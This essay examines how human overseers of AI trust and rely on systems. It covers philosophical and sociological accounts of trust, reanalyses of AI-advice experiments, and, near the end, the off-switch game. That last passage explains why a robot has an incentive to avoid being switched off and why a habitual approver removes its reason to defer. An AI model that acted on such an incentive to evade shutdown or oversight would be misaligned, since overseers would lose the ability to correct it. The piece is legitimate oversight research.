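# Non-instrumental trust and its place in human oversight of AI

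## Trust, reliance and the human overseer

In human oversight of AI, a person, the overseer, can accept, correct or stop what an AI system proposes or does. Oversight works only if overseers let good proposals through and catch bad ones, so its designers need some idea of how overseers decide. A common model of the overseer is an expected-utility calculator, an idealised person who picks the option with the highest probability-weighted payoff. Such a person weighs, case by case, how likely the system is to be right and how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have described other kinds of trust, which rest on a relationship, an institution or habit. These can all be non-instrumental, meaning that a person places or keeps the trust without weighing what it will bring. An overseer who trusts in one of these ways may ignore the likelihood and consequences of a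 mistake, and a safeguard that relies on the overseer weighing them may then fail.

Suppose an AI system in a firm's accounts office reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and proposes payments. A clerk must approve each payment before any money leaves the account. The clerk can approve on sight or first spend ten minutes comparing the invoice with the order. Recovering a wrong payment takes a hundred minutes of calls and paperwork.

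### Reliance and trust

When the clerk approves a system's output on sight, the clerk is relying on it. Reliance means acting on a system's output, which is behaviour that anyone with access to the logs can count. Trust is an attitude of accepting vulnerability to another party, which the logs don't record. Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions make a similar distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how that field measures its concepts, treats trust as the user's subjective perception and reliance as accepting or rejecting advice.

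Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A clerk with a hundred invoices and one hour left may approve them all despite serious misgivings about the AI system, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. A clerk who thinks highly of the system may still open every invoice because the firm's rules require it. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) retells a standard philosophical example of reliance without trust, in which the people of Königsberg supposedly timed part of their day by Immanuel Kant's punctual walk. They relied on Kant, but he had promised them nothing and would not have betrayed them by staying home.

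Approval is a little crude even as a measure of reliance. If the clerk had already recognised the supplier and the amount, and would have paid anyway, then the clerk agreed with the system but did not rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* raises this problem about acceptance data in general.

### Trust as a bet

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay of 1981–82, analysed the placing of trust as a bet, and he restated the analysis in a book of 1990. Three quantities matter. Let p be the chance that the other party honours the trust, G what the truster gains in that case, and L what the truster loses otherwise. A rational truster who neither seeks nor avoids risk should trust if

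p / (1 − p) > L / G

and should be indifferent if the two sides are equal. The condition says that the expected gain, pG, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − p)L. Rearranged, it gives a threshold: trust if p is greater than L / (L + G).

For the clerk, compared with opening the invoice, approving a correct payment on sight gains ten minutes and approving a wrong one loses ninety: the hundred spent on recovery, less the ten saved by not checking. Counting in units of ten minutes, the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, so the clerk should approve on sight only if the system is right more than 90% of the time. At 95%, a hundred approvals save 950 minutes and cost 450. At 85% they save 850 and cost 1,350. Only the ratio of loss to gain sets the bar: with equal stakes it falls to 50%, and with a loss ninety-nine times the gain it rises to 99%. (The sum assumes that opening the invoice always reveals the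 error, which flatters clerks.)

The p in the formula is the system's accuracy on the kind of invoice the clerk is handling. Suppose the system is right on 99% of typed invoices and 79% of handwritten ones, and that four in five are typed. Its overall accuracy is then 95%, well above the threshold for relying on it, but the clerk should still open every handwritten invoice, because doing so raises the net saving per hundred invoices from 500 minutes to 720. This is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system to the degree, and in the cases, that its reliability warrants.

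Coleman's leading example was a loan. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon, needing £200,000 within half an hour to get a ship released from an Amsterdam yard. The manager arranged it in minutes, with no contract or paperwork. The manager knew exactly how much the bank could lose, but the gain was some unspecified future business, and the chance of repayment had to be judged. The manager described such decisions as "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity". If the bank had expected to earn £2,000 from the favour (an invented figure), the chance of repayment would have needed to be above 99%. Coleman used such cases to explain why trusters look for information. It moves their estimate of the chance that the other party will prove trustworthy away from the break-even point, where a small error would reverse the decision. A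 clerk who opens a sample of invoices each week to see how the system is doing is gathering this kind of information.

### Whether a bet is trust

Coleman's formula takes p as given. The political scientist Russell Hardin offered an account of where a truster's confidence comes from, which he restated in *Internet Capital* (2004). On his view, I trust you when I am quite sure that you value our continuing relationship enough to count my interests among your own. He called this "encapsulated interest". Such trust is a belief about the other party's interests, and it covers only particular matters. Cook explains in *Trust in Society* that Hardin's relation has three parts, with A trusting B to do X, so I may trust you with my mail and my cat but not with my car.

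An invoice-matching program has no stake in a continuing relationship with the clerk, but the company that sells it does, because it wants the contract renewed. The clerk could therefore trust the vendor, in Hardin's sense, more easily than the product. Hardin pointed to other devices, such as third-party certification, for cases where we must rely on people we cannot trust in this sense.

Hardin also insisted that people can only reason from what they know. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* he argued that early experience may shape a person's later capacity for trust, with bad experience tending to lower it. A clerk who once worked with a dreadful system may therefore open far too many invoices and still be calculating, but from a p that is too low. To test whether overseers are calculators, one needs to see whether they respond to reliability and stakes as they understand them,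 because even a calculator can rely on a system too much or too little.

The economist Oliver Williamson objected to calling any of this trust. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, Williamson (1993) argued that two facts fully explain the Hambros loan, without adding that the manager trusted the shipowner: the bank knew the shipowner better than other lenders did, and it had the best prospect of his future business. "Calculative trust is a contradiction in terms", he wrote. He reserved the word "trust" for family, friends and lovers, who do not monitor one another, are inclined to forgive and treat the relationship as all or nothing.

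This restricts the word severely, since most people would say that they trust their dentist. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, accepts Williamson's slogan but not his conclusion. Cohen separates what trusting is from why someone does it. On this account, to trust is to rely on the other party's commitment rather than on a contract, a penalty or a forecast of the other party's profits. A firm may have calculated reasons for entering into such a relationship, but once in it the firm really does trust the other party. Whether a firm trusts is a psychological fact about that firm, and Cohen concedes that nobody could tell from outside. Two firms doing business without a contract look the same whether one relies on the other's word or is betting on the other's greed.

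Williamson and Cohen both take monitoring to be incompatible with trust. Read strictly, this means that an overseer, whose job is to monitor, cannot trust. But Cohen allows trust to be partial, so a party trusts to the degree that it accepts a commitment and gives up safeguards. By extension, a clerk who checks one invoice in five can still take the other four on trust.

### Two meanings of "non-instrumental"

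The phrase "non-instrumental trust" can mean trust that does not rest on calculated benefit, or trust that people value for its own sake. The two meanings are easy to confuse because friendship provides examples of both.

Simpson (2023) argues in *The Value of Trust* that trust has instrumental value because it lets people achieve more than they could alone, and "interpersonal" value because it expresses respect and is part of what friendship is. If I ask you the way to the station, thank you for your answer and then ask the person next to you the same question, I have insulted you, even if I end up with more accurate directions.

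A clerk who approves invoices out of habit is not calculating, and nobody need value the habit. Simpson's egoist is the reverse case. She makes a show of trusting people because she calculates that they will cooperate more if they feel respected, and so she exploits the value that others place on trust. From here on, "non-instrumental" means only that the trust does not rest on calculated benefit.

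Simpson also distinguishes trust that follows the evidence, which responds mainly to reasons for thinking the other party trustworthy, from trust that goes beyond the evidence, which responds mainly to the relationship. For example, a shopkeeper who puts a convicted petty thief on the till may have no firm view about whether he will steal. She does it because he will never get back into ordinary life if everyone acts on his record. Simpson defends such cases as genuine trust but argues that trust should normally follow the evidence.

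This contrast is separate from the question of whether someone calculates. A clerk who approves on sight because "it's nearly always right", and who has never considered what a wrong payment costs, is following the evidence. But the clerk has not made Coleman's comparison, because they have considered p but not L or G.

### What each account predicts

Relational trust rests on the other party's perceived goodwill, commitment or standing towards the truster. The philosophers Baier, Holton, Jones and Hawley have each developed a version of it. A clerk would show this kind of trust by approving payments because the system, or the people behind it, seem to be on the clerk's side.

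Institutional trust, which the sociologists Luhmann and Zucker wrote about, is based on the roles, rules and organisations supporting a person or a system. With this kind of trust, the clerk approves because the auditors passed the software and the finance director is responsible for losses, though the clerk may have no opinion about the software.

In habitual trust, a person repeats a response and no longer judges the case at hand first. A clerk giving a thousandth approval, for example, may press the button simply because it has appeared. Nguyen's work on unquestioning reliance and Möllering's on the leap involved in trust are both relevant to this habit.

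The accounts differ over what should change the clerk's behaviour:

| Account | The clerk approves less readily when | The clerk should be unmoved by |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | the system errs more often, or a wrong payment costs more | a friendlier interface that carries no news about errors or costs |
| Relational trust | the system or its makers seem indifferent or self-serving | a rise in errors that looks like honest bad luck |
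| Institutional trust | the auditors withdraw their approval, or nobody is answerable for losses | the system's manner |
| Habit | something breaks the routine | a larger sum on the next invoice |

These clerks are idealised, and the real predictions overlap more than the table suggests. Intermediaries have a large place in Coleman's theory. An adviser offers only judgement and risks only a reputation for it, while a guarantor bears the loss if things go wrong, as Hambros did for the Amsterdam bank that paid the yard. A calculator cares about both, because sound advice from the auditors justifies a higher p, and a finance director who absorbs the losses lowers the clerk's own L. Apparent goodwill can be evidence too, because a vendor who means well probably fixes faults sooner. So one ordinary approval may fit all four accounts, and so may a month of them.

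Telling the accounts apart requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed. If the time needed to recover a wrong payment rises tenfold, to 1,000 minutes, and the clerk knows it, the net loss is 990 minutes against a gain of ten, and the threshold rises from 90% to 99%. If the system is right 95% of the time on every sort of invoice, a clerk who calculates will start opening invoices immediately, while a clerk who acts from habit will carry on as before. If instead only the name of the certifying body changes, and error rates and recovery times stay fixed and known, a clerk who calculates has no reason to react.

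One remaining hard case is a clerk with thousands of small invoices, who might sensibly decide, once, to stop thinking about each of them because thinking takes time and effort. In Cohen's terms, the clerk's trust would then originate in a calculation without being one. As long as conditions hold, this clerk is indistinguishable from one who trusts purely out of habit. The difference would be whether the clerk starts weighing things up again when the stakes change.

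There is also little reason to expect a single account of trust to fit every case. Simpson argues that trust takes several forms, and that attempts to define it as one attitude have failed because every proposed definition has easy counterexamples. If that is right, different overseers may trust in different ways, and the same overseer may trust in different ways at different times.

### Can anyone trust an AI?

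Relational trust seems to need a party that can bear goodwill, so several philosophers deny that AI is a proper object of trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued against the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines had asked for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in its makers. On Ryan's account, the truster has confidence in the other party, believes it competent and is vulnerable to it, and AI can satisfy all three conditions. But trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and a belief that the other party acts from goodwill or a normative commitment. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet these further conditions because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. That leaves the "rational account" of trust as prediction, which Ryan classes as mere reliance. This is close to Williamson's argument that the word "trust" has nothing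 left to describe once everything except calculation is removed. Ryan also worries that talk of trusting AI shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it. The paper was about narrow systems, built for limited tasks, though its argument from emotion and responsibility does not obviously depend on that.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, reach a similar verdict and add that trust in AI is unnecessary. They hold that trusting someone means expecting that person to do the right thing for the right reasons, and that current systems cannot recognise moral reasons. In their view, a decision-maker only needs to know how reliable the system is. Developers can communicate this through measures such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's alarms that are genuine with the share of genuine cases it catches. The overseer they recommend is close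 to Coleman's calculator with a well-informed p. Their argument covers machine-learning systems trained on data with known right answers. It is strongest for tasks like invoice matching, and much less useful to an overseer whose general-purpose assistant has just taken on a task on which nobody has measured its performance.

Viehoff surveys several philosophers' opposing accounts, in which we can trust something that is not an agent. Nickel holds that we trust a system when we give it discretion over something we value and expect it to serve its function because it ought to, and that its designers are to blame if it fails. Ferrario and colleagues define "simple trust" as willingness to rely on something without seeking further information about what it can do. By that definition, the clerk starts to trust the system when the checking stops, which is also when oversight lapses.

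In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their critics, Simion and Kelp appeal to ordinary speech. People say they trust their well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck, and anyone who holds that they are all mistaken has to explain the mistake. Their positive view, as *Beyond the algorithm* summarises it, ties trustworthiness to obligations that come from a thing's function, which includes both what its designers meant it to do and what it has a record of doing successfully.

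Viehoff finds the best-known arguments against trusting non-agents inconclusive and points out a drawback of accepting them. If software is the wrong kind of thing to trust, it is presumably also the wrong kind of thing to distrust, and people lose a useful word for systems that fall short of what they ought to do. This seems a fair point, though Ryan could answer that the distrust should be directed at the developers. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) continue the debate in *Honesty and Its Limits*, where they define honest acts as acts that give someone reason for trust. They conclude that because honesty is tied to trust and not to mere reliance, it applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

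Research on overseers can go ahead while this dispute continues. Dorsch and Deroy separate how people behave towards AI from how they ought to behave, and almost all of the dispute concerns how they ought to behave. An experimenter who wants to know whether perceived goodwill raises approval rates can vary how well-meaning a system appears and count the approvals. This works even if the system has no intentions, because a false belief about intentions can influence a clerk as easily as a true one. The philosophical question becomes relevant again when someone uses the result. If a warmer manner does raise approvals, then on Ryan's view a vendor who adds warmth for that purpose is encouraging a mistake about what the software is. On Nickel's view, the clerk may properly expect the system to do its job, and the vendor owes the clerk a system that does it.

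## The rational benchmark in studies of AI advice

In most experiments on AI advice, a participant answers a question, sees an AI system's answer and then gives a final answer, which the researchers check against the truth. By the usual definition, people rely appropriately if they accept the AI's answer when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. This definition depends on whether the AI was correct, which participants could not have known. A clerk who always follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 counts as over-relying the one time it is wrong, even though the clerk may have had no better policy.

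Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition also leads to contradictions. When people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet in several such studies, most of the loss came from people accepting the AI's mistakes, which looks like relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who maximises expected payoff, so their work is a good place to examine whether this field assumes that overseers only calculate payoffs.

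### How the model works

The model has two recommenders, one human and one AI, and a decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and picks one. In practice the human recommender and the decision-maker are usually the same person, who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's. The reliance level, γ, is then

γ = Pr(the decision-maker picks the AI's answer | the AI and the human disagree)

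Cases of agreement, which inflate a simple count of approvals, drop out.

Four scores follow, each an average payoff:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is what the ideal decision-maker earns if she knows how good each recommender is overall but cannot look at individual cases. All she can do is always follow the AI or always follow the human, so R₀ is the better of those two scores.
- The rational benchmark, R, is what she earns once she can look. For each case she works out how likely each answer is to be right, given everything she sees, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. Her own reliance level is the appropriate one. Anyone above it over-relies and anyone below it under-relies.
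- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rm, is what she earns if she must accept the AI's answer exactly as often as some real person did, but may choose where. She ranks the disagreements by how much better she expects the AI's answer to be, and accepts from the top until she has used up the quota.
- The behavioural score, B, is what the real person earned.

The gap between R and B is the person's total loss, and Rm divides it in two:

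reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from accepting the AI's answer too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss from accepting it in the wrong cases. Both losses are divided by R − R₀, the most a person could gain by judging case by case instead of always following the better recommender. If the two losses sum to more than 1, the person would have done better by always following that recommender.

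Measuring in payoffs avoids treating an acceptance rate as wrong when it makes little difference to the result. If both recommenders are only guessing, for example, every acceptance rate earns about the same payoff.

### A hundred disagreements

Suppose a reviewer and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, each worth one point, and the AI is right on 60 of them. The reviewer is right on the other 40. Always following the AI scores 60, which is the baseline. A reviewer who could always tell which answer was right would score 100, so the reviewer's judgement can add up to 40 points to the baseline.

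A reviewer who accepts 60 of the AI's answers has the ideal acceptance rate. But if the reviewer picks those 60 at random, 36 of them will be right, and so will 16 of the reviewer's own 40 answers. The total is 52 right answers, eight fewer than the reviewer would get by always following the AI.

| Reviewer | AI answers accepted | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
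| Always knows who is right | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts 60 at random | 60 | 52 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 40 | 1.5 | 0 |

By the usual definition, the random reviewer over-relied 24 times and under-relied 24 times. A trainer who saw only the over-reliance figure might urge more scepticism. If the reviewer then accepted only 40 answers, still at random, the score would fall to 48.

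Real reviewers can't always tell who is right, and the benchmark accounts for this. Suppose the 100 disagreements are split evenly between typed invoices, where the AI is right on 45 of 50, and handwritten ones, where it is right on 15 of 50, and the reviewer has no other information. The best policy is to follow the AI only on typed invoices, which scores 80. The appropriate reliance level is now 50%, so accepting 60 at random is slight over-reliance, with a reliance loss of 0.2 and a discrimination loss of 1.2. If the reviewer couldn't see which invoices were handwritten, the best policy would be to accept the AI's answer on all 100. The right acceptance rate therefore depends on what the reviewer can see as well as on how often the AI is right.

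### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the model to data from three well-known experiments. In the first, from 2019, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with varying amounts of AI help. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. People who were told the AI's accuracy had a similar reliance loss to people who were shown a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, but a smaller discrimination loss.

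Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided the first problem by matching the AI's accuracy to people's. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of Bansal's experiment that used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied too much on the AI, because explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

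The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. The mis-reliant benchmark was close to the full benchmark in every condition. Most of the loss came from discrimination, meaning that people accepted about the right number of answers but misjudged which ones to accept. A general warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem of over-acceptance. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to show where the AI is likely to succeed or fail.

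How much to trust this result depends on how Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark. Each LSAT question's text is nearly unique, so nobody can calculate how often the AI is right on questions just like it. In the main analysis, they let the ideal decision-maker treat the recorded outcomes as known, like the reviewer in the top row of the table. They call this an upper bound, and it exaggerates how much a real person could have gained. They then calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, as in the example of typed and handwritten invoices, and they report that their conclusions held.

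In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, while others had to commit to their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, committing first brought people closer to the right acceptance rate but slightly increased their discrimination loss. Asking for an independent answer first, a common safeguard, may therefore correct how often people defer to the AI without helping them recognize when they should.

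Studies mostly use simpler measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance. Ten used a newer measure, relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Nine used relative self-reliance, which is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. The random reviewer above scores 60% and 40% on these. On yes-or-no questions, the two figures add up to about 100% for anyone who accepts answers at random, whatever their acceptance rate, so together they can show that someone isn't telling good advice from bad. But neither figure shows how much better anyone could have done with the information available.

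The evidence is also narrow. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven experiments simulated the AI. Most of this research covers one-off interactions and questions with a known right answer.

### Yardstick, prediction and premise

Whether this research assumes that overseers weigh costs and benefits depends on how the model of rational choice is used. Researchers can use the model as a benchmark, to measure how far people fall short of the best possible score, or as a prediction that people do weigh costs and benefits. Designers can also use it as a premise, building a safeguard that works only if people do so.

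Guo and colleagues use the rational benchmark mainly as a standard for comparison, which doesn't require anyone to calculate. Their results are interesting because people did not match it. They do assume, however, that people form their own view of each case and consult the AI's before deciding, and they warn that the measurements will be inaccurate if people ignore the AI or accept its answer without thinking. The model is therefore a poor fit for a clerk who approves payments purely out of habit.

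The two losses are also little help in explaining why people lost points. Guo and colleagues mention two possible causes of discrimination loss, misjudging the AI and misjudging oneself. Non-instrumental trust could produce the same figures. If the AI's tone had nothing to do with its accuracy, a reviewer who accepted the 60 friendliest answers would score about 52, like the random reviewer. A reviewer who accepted everything, whether out of habit or because the auditors had approved the system, would have a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. To find out whether people calculate, researchers have to change how much people gain or lose by relying on the AI and see whether their behavior changes.

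### Paying people to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report five studies with 731 participants. They argue that over-reliance is a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit, perhaps unconsciously, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth the effort.

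Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path as an explanation, and when it was wrong the path ran through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

The first study varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. People over-relied more on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the path made no difference on easy mazes, where checking already took little effort, but reduced over-reliance on hard ones (50 by 50). It did not help on medium mazes, though the researchers had expected it to. In the second study, explanations written as a list of directions ("left, left, up") led to more over-reliance than highlighted paths, presumably because the directions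 were tedious to follow. A small exploratory study then coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong answers.

The fourth study varied the reward, using hard mazes and 114 participants. Each correct answer earned one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. For a participant who calculates the expected payoff and always solves the maze when she tries, checking the AI's answer raises the chance of a bonus from 80% to 100%, which is worth a fifth of a cent at the low rate and ten cents at the high rate. Participants over-relied less at the high rate, as the theory predicts.

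In the final study, participants could give up some of their pay to get an explanation along with the AI's suggestion. They gave up more for explanations on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions.

This is good evidence that people respond to effort and reward, and it counts against the idea that they accept AI advice purely from habit. But each participant in the bonus study worked with the AI on only about 16 test mazes after a short training phase, which is hardly long enough to form a habit. People can also respond in the right direction without maximising expected payoff. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people as "satisficers", who put in only as much effort as seems good enough.

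The studies also could not show whether calculation outweighs other kinds of trust, because the researchers tried to remove trust as a factor. They called the system "the AI", described its answers as suggestions that people could reject, and gave no accuracy figures and no feedback during the test. People had little basis for relational trust, and no institution vouched for the system. They responded to effort and money, which were the considerations that remained.

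The practical lesson for designers is to make checking easy. This applies best to tasks where an explanation can expose an error as plainly as a line through a wall, and the researchers note that real explanations are rarely so good. The same reasoning implies that if a calculating overseer has to do the checking but someone else is harmed by mistakes, she will rely on the AI too much, and doing so will be rational from her point of view.

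### Showing people a confidence score

A common safeguard is to display the AI's confidence in each answer. This assumes that users will follow confident answers and scrutinise doubtful ones. In terms of Coleman's condition, the designer supplies p, and the user decides whether it is high enough given the possible gain and loss. Developers usually aim for calibrated scores, so that about 70% of the answers marked 70% are correct.

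Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match whether its answer is right. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence matched its correctness on eight puzzles (high when right or low when wrong), was mismatched on seven (high when wrong or low when right), and was medium on the other five.

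Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between first and final answers when the confidence label matched whether the suggestion was right, but by only two points when it did not. People gave up correct answers more readily when a wrong suggestion was labelled high confidence. They were also much more likely to stick to a wrong answer when the right suggestion was labelled low confidence. The ratio of sticking to switching was then 6.29, compared with 0.54 when the right suggestion was labelled high confidence.

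So people did adjust to the scores, as the premise requires, but they did so whether or not the label was accurate. It was accurate for only eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, and a calculator who knew this would have paid it little attention. She would have accepted most of the AI's answers, because the AI got 50% of the puzzles right, while people in a pilot study got about 26% right alone. Participants knew none of these figures, so they may have been calculating from poor information or simply trusting the label.

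Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people partly sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated the advice as slightly more useful when the label fitted (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). I would not rely on this, because the gap between high-confidence advice (2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87) was far larger. The study also judges calibration answer by answer, in hindsight. A system that is right on 90% of its high-confidence answers is well calibrated in the ordinary sense, but the study would count one in ten of those answers as miscalibrated. And since every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, some of the effect may come from the puzzles.

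*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that designers cannot always rely on properly calibrated scores alone, even when the user is rational. Users also have their own opinions, and a score that is right on average can be wrong among the cases where the user feels sure.

Here is an invented example. A doctor must decide which of 200 patients to treat, and treating is worthwhile if the patient is more likely than not to benefit. An AI system gives half of the patients a 40% chance of benefiting and the other half 60%. The doctor leans towards treating half of each group. The cells show how many patients would actually benefit:

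| | Doctor leans against treating | Doctor leans towards treating |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score is 40% | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| AI's score is 60% | 15 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the first hundred patients benefit and 60 of the second. The doctor's leanings are also informative, because 55% of the patients the doctor favours treating benefit, compared with 45% of the rest. The best policy is to treat only the top-left and bottom-right groups, which gives 150 correct decisions, but no sensible-looking rule does this. Both opinions are least favourable about the top-left patients, so a doctor who becomes more willing to treat as either opinion becomes more favourable can treat them only by treating everybody. Such a doctor can make at most 140 correct decisions.

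Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. It holds when higher confidence, whether the AI's or the user's, never goes with a lower actual chance of the outcome. One way to achieve it is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would ask for the doctor's opinion first and then report 60%, 20%, 30% or 90%, and the doctor could treat every patient whose reported chance is above 50%.

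Their evidence from real decisions is suggestive at best. They used existing data on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. People shifted further towards the AI's view the higher its confidence was, as the theory assumes. People with AI help beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, where alignment was best. But the differences were small. On a standard measure of accuracy, people with AI help scored 84.7% at recognising cities, compared with 84.4% for the AI alone. At guessing incomes, where alignment was worst, they scored 79.9%, compared with 80.0%. The researchers advised caution and called for an experiment.

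*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Players guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65, after seeing 21 of the cards and a perfectly calibrated AI estimate. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups ended on the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But the groups differed in the evidence they had seen as well as in alignment. A cleaner comparison kept the misleading cards and recalibrated only the AI's scores, which improved decisions by about two points.

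*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can also help people learn more quickly how best to combine their own opinion with the AI's. For now, the design premise is about half right. People do respond to confidence scores, but they cannot be relied on to notice when a score is misleading, and even a good score may combine badly with what they already think. Raees and Papangelis list one study's attempt to show users the AI's uncertainty among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

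### Calibrated trust in its original setting

The idea that trust should be calibrated is older than these experiments. Researchers usually trace it to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review prompted partly by accidents. In one, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automatic controllers that would have helped them.

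Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add two requirements that later work often leaves out. Trust has good resolution if it rises and falls appreciably with the system's capability, and it is specific if it attaches to particular functions instead of the system as a whole. If a clerk trusts an invoice system equally on typed and handwritten invoices, that trust may be well calibrated overall, but it lacks specificity and will cause discrimination loss.

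Lee and See thought calculation was only part of how people arrive at trust. They described three processes that work together. In the analytic process, people reason about what the system is likely to do. In the analogical process, they follow rules or compare the system to familiar cases, which takes less effort. In the affective process, they go by how they feel about the system. Lee and See argued that trust matters most when the automation is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. They write that in organisations, trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical".

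Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee studied how software phrases its advice. People with dominant personalities tended to prefer computers that said "You should definitely do this", while submissive people tended to prefer ones that said "Perhaps you should do this". A person weighing the advice rationally should ignore the phrasing unless it reflects the system's real confidence.

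## The human in the off-switch game and in debate

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Two of its best-known theoretical proposals give a human the final decision. In the off-switch game, a human can stop a robot before it acts. In AI safety via debate, a human judges an argument between two AI systems. Both proposals come with mathematical results, so we can check how much calculation the human must do for those results to hold.

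### A robot that can wait

Almost any goal gives a robot a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working.

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering one action, whose value to the human is u. The human knows u, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot tries to get the human as much value as possible. It can act at once, which yields u, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait. The human then either permits the action, which yields u, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

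Let π(u) be the chance that the human permits an action worth u. Then

value of waiting = E[π(u)u]

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about u. Without the human, the robot would act if E[u] were positive and switch off otherwise, so the best it can do alone is max(E[u], 0).

A perfectly rational human permits good actions and stops bad ones, so π(u)u equals max(u, 0) and waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[u], 0), because max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0 for every u. It is strictly greater if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so even a very confident robot does best by waiting.

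In the earlier example of the clerk's invoices, a correct payment is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −90, and the system is right 95% of the time. The game subtracts nothing for the clerk's attention. The system earns an average of 5 per payment if it pays without asking and 9.5 if it waits for a perfect clerk.

### A human who always gives the same answer

Now suppose the human permits actions with a fixed probability q, whatever u is. Someone who approves out of habit does this, and so does someone who approves without looking at the payment because the vendor means well or the auditors passed the software. Waiting is then worth qE[u]. That lies between 0 and E[u], so it can at most match the best the robot can do without waiting, as it does when the human permits everything and E[u] is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off by such a human to being struck by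 lightning, since the robot learns nothing about u from either.

Any penalty for asking breaks the tie in favor of not asking. In the later model of *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI incurs a small penalty for asking, and the human can then either oversee or trust. If the AI asks and the human trusts, the only effect is the penalty. An overseer who approves everything therefore lets bad actions through and removes the AI's reason to ask.

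A human who is only somewhat sensitive to u can restore some of the value:

| The clerk permits | Value of waiting (acting alone earns 5) |
|---|---|
| All correct payments and no wrong ones | 9.5 |
| 90% of correct payments and 50% of wrong ones | 6.3 |
| Every payment | 5 |
| 90% of correct payments and 80% of wrong ones | 4.95 |
| 95% of payments, at random | 4.75 |

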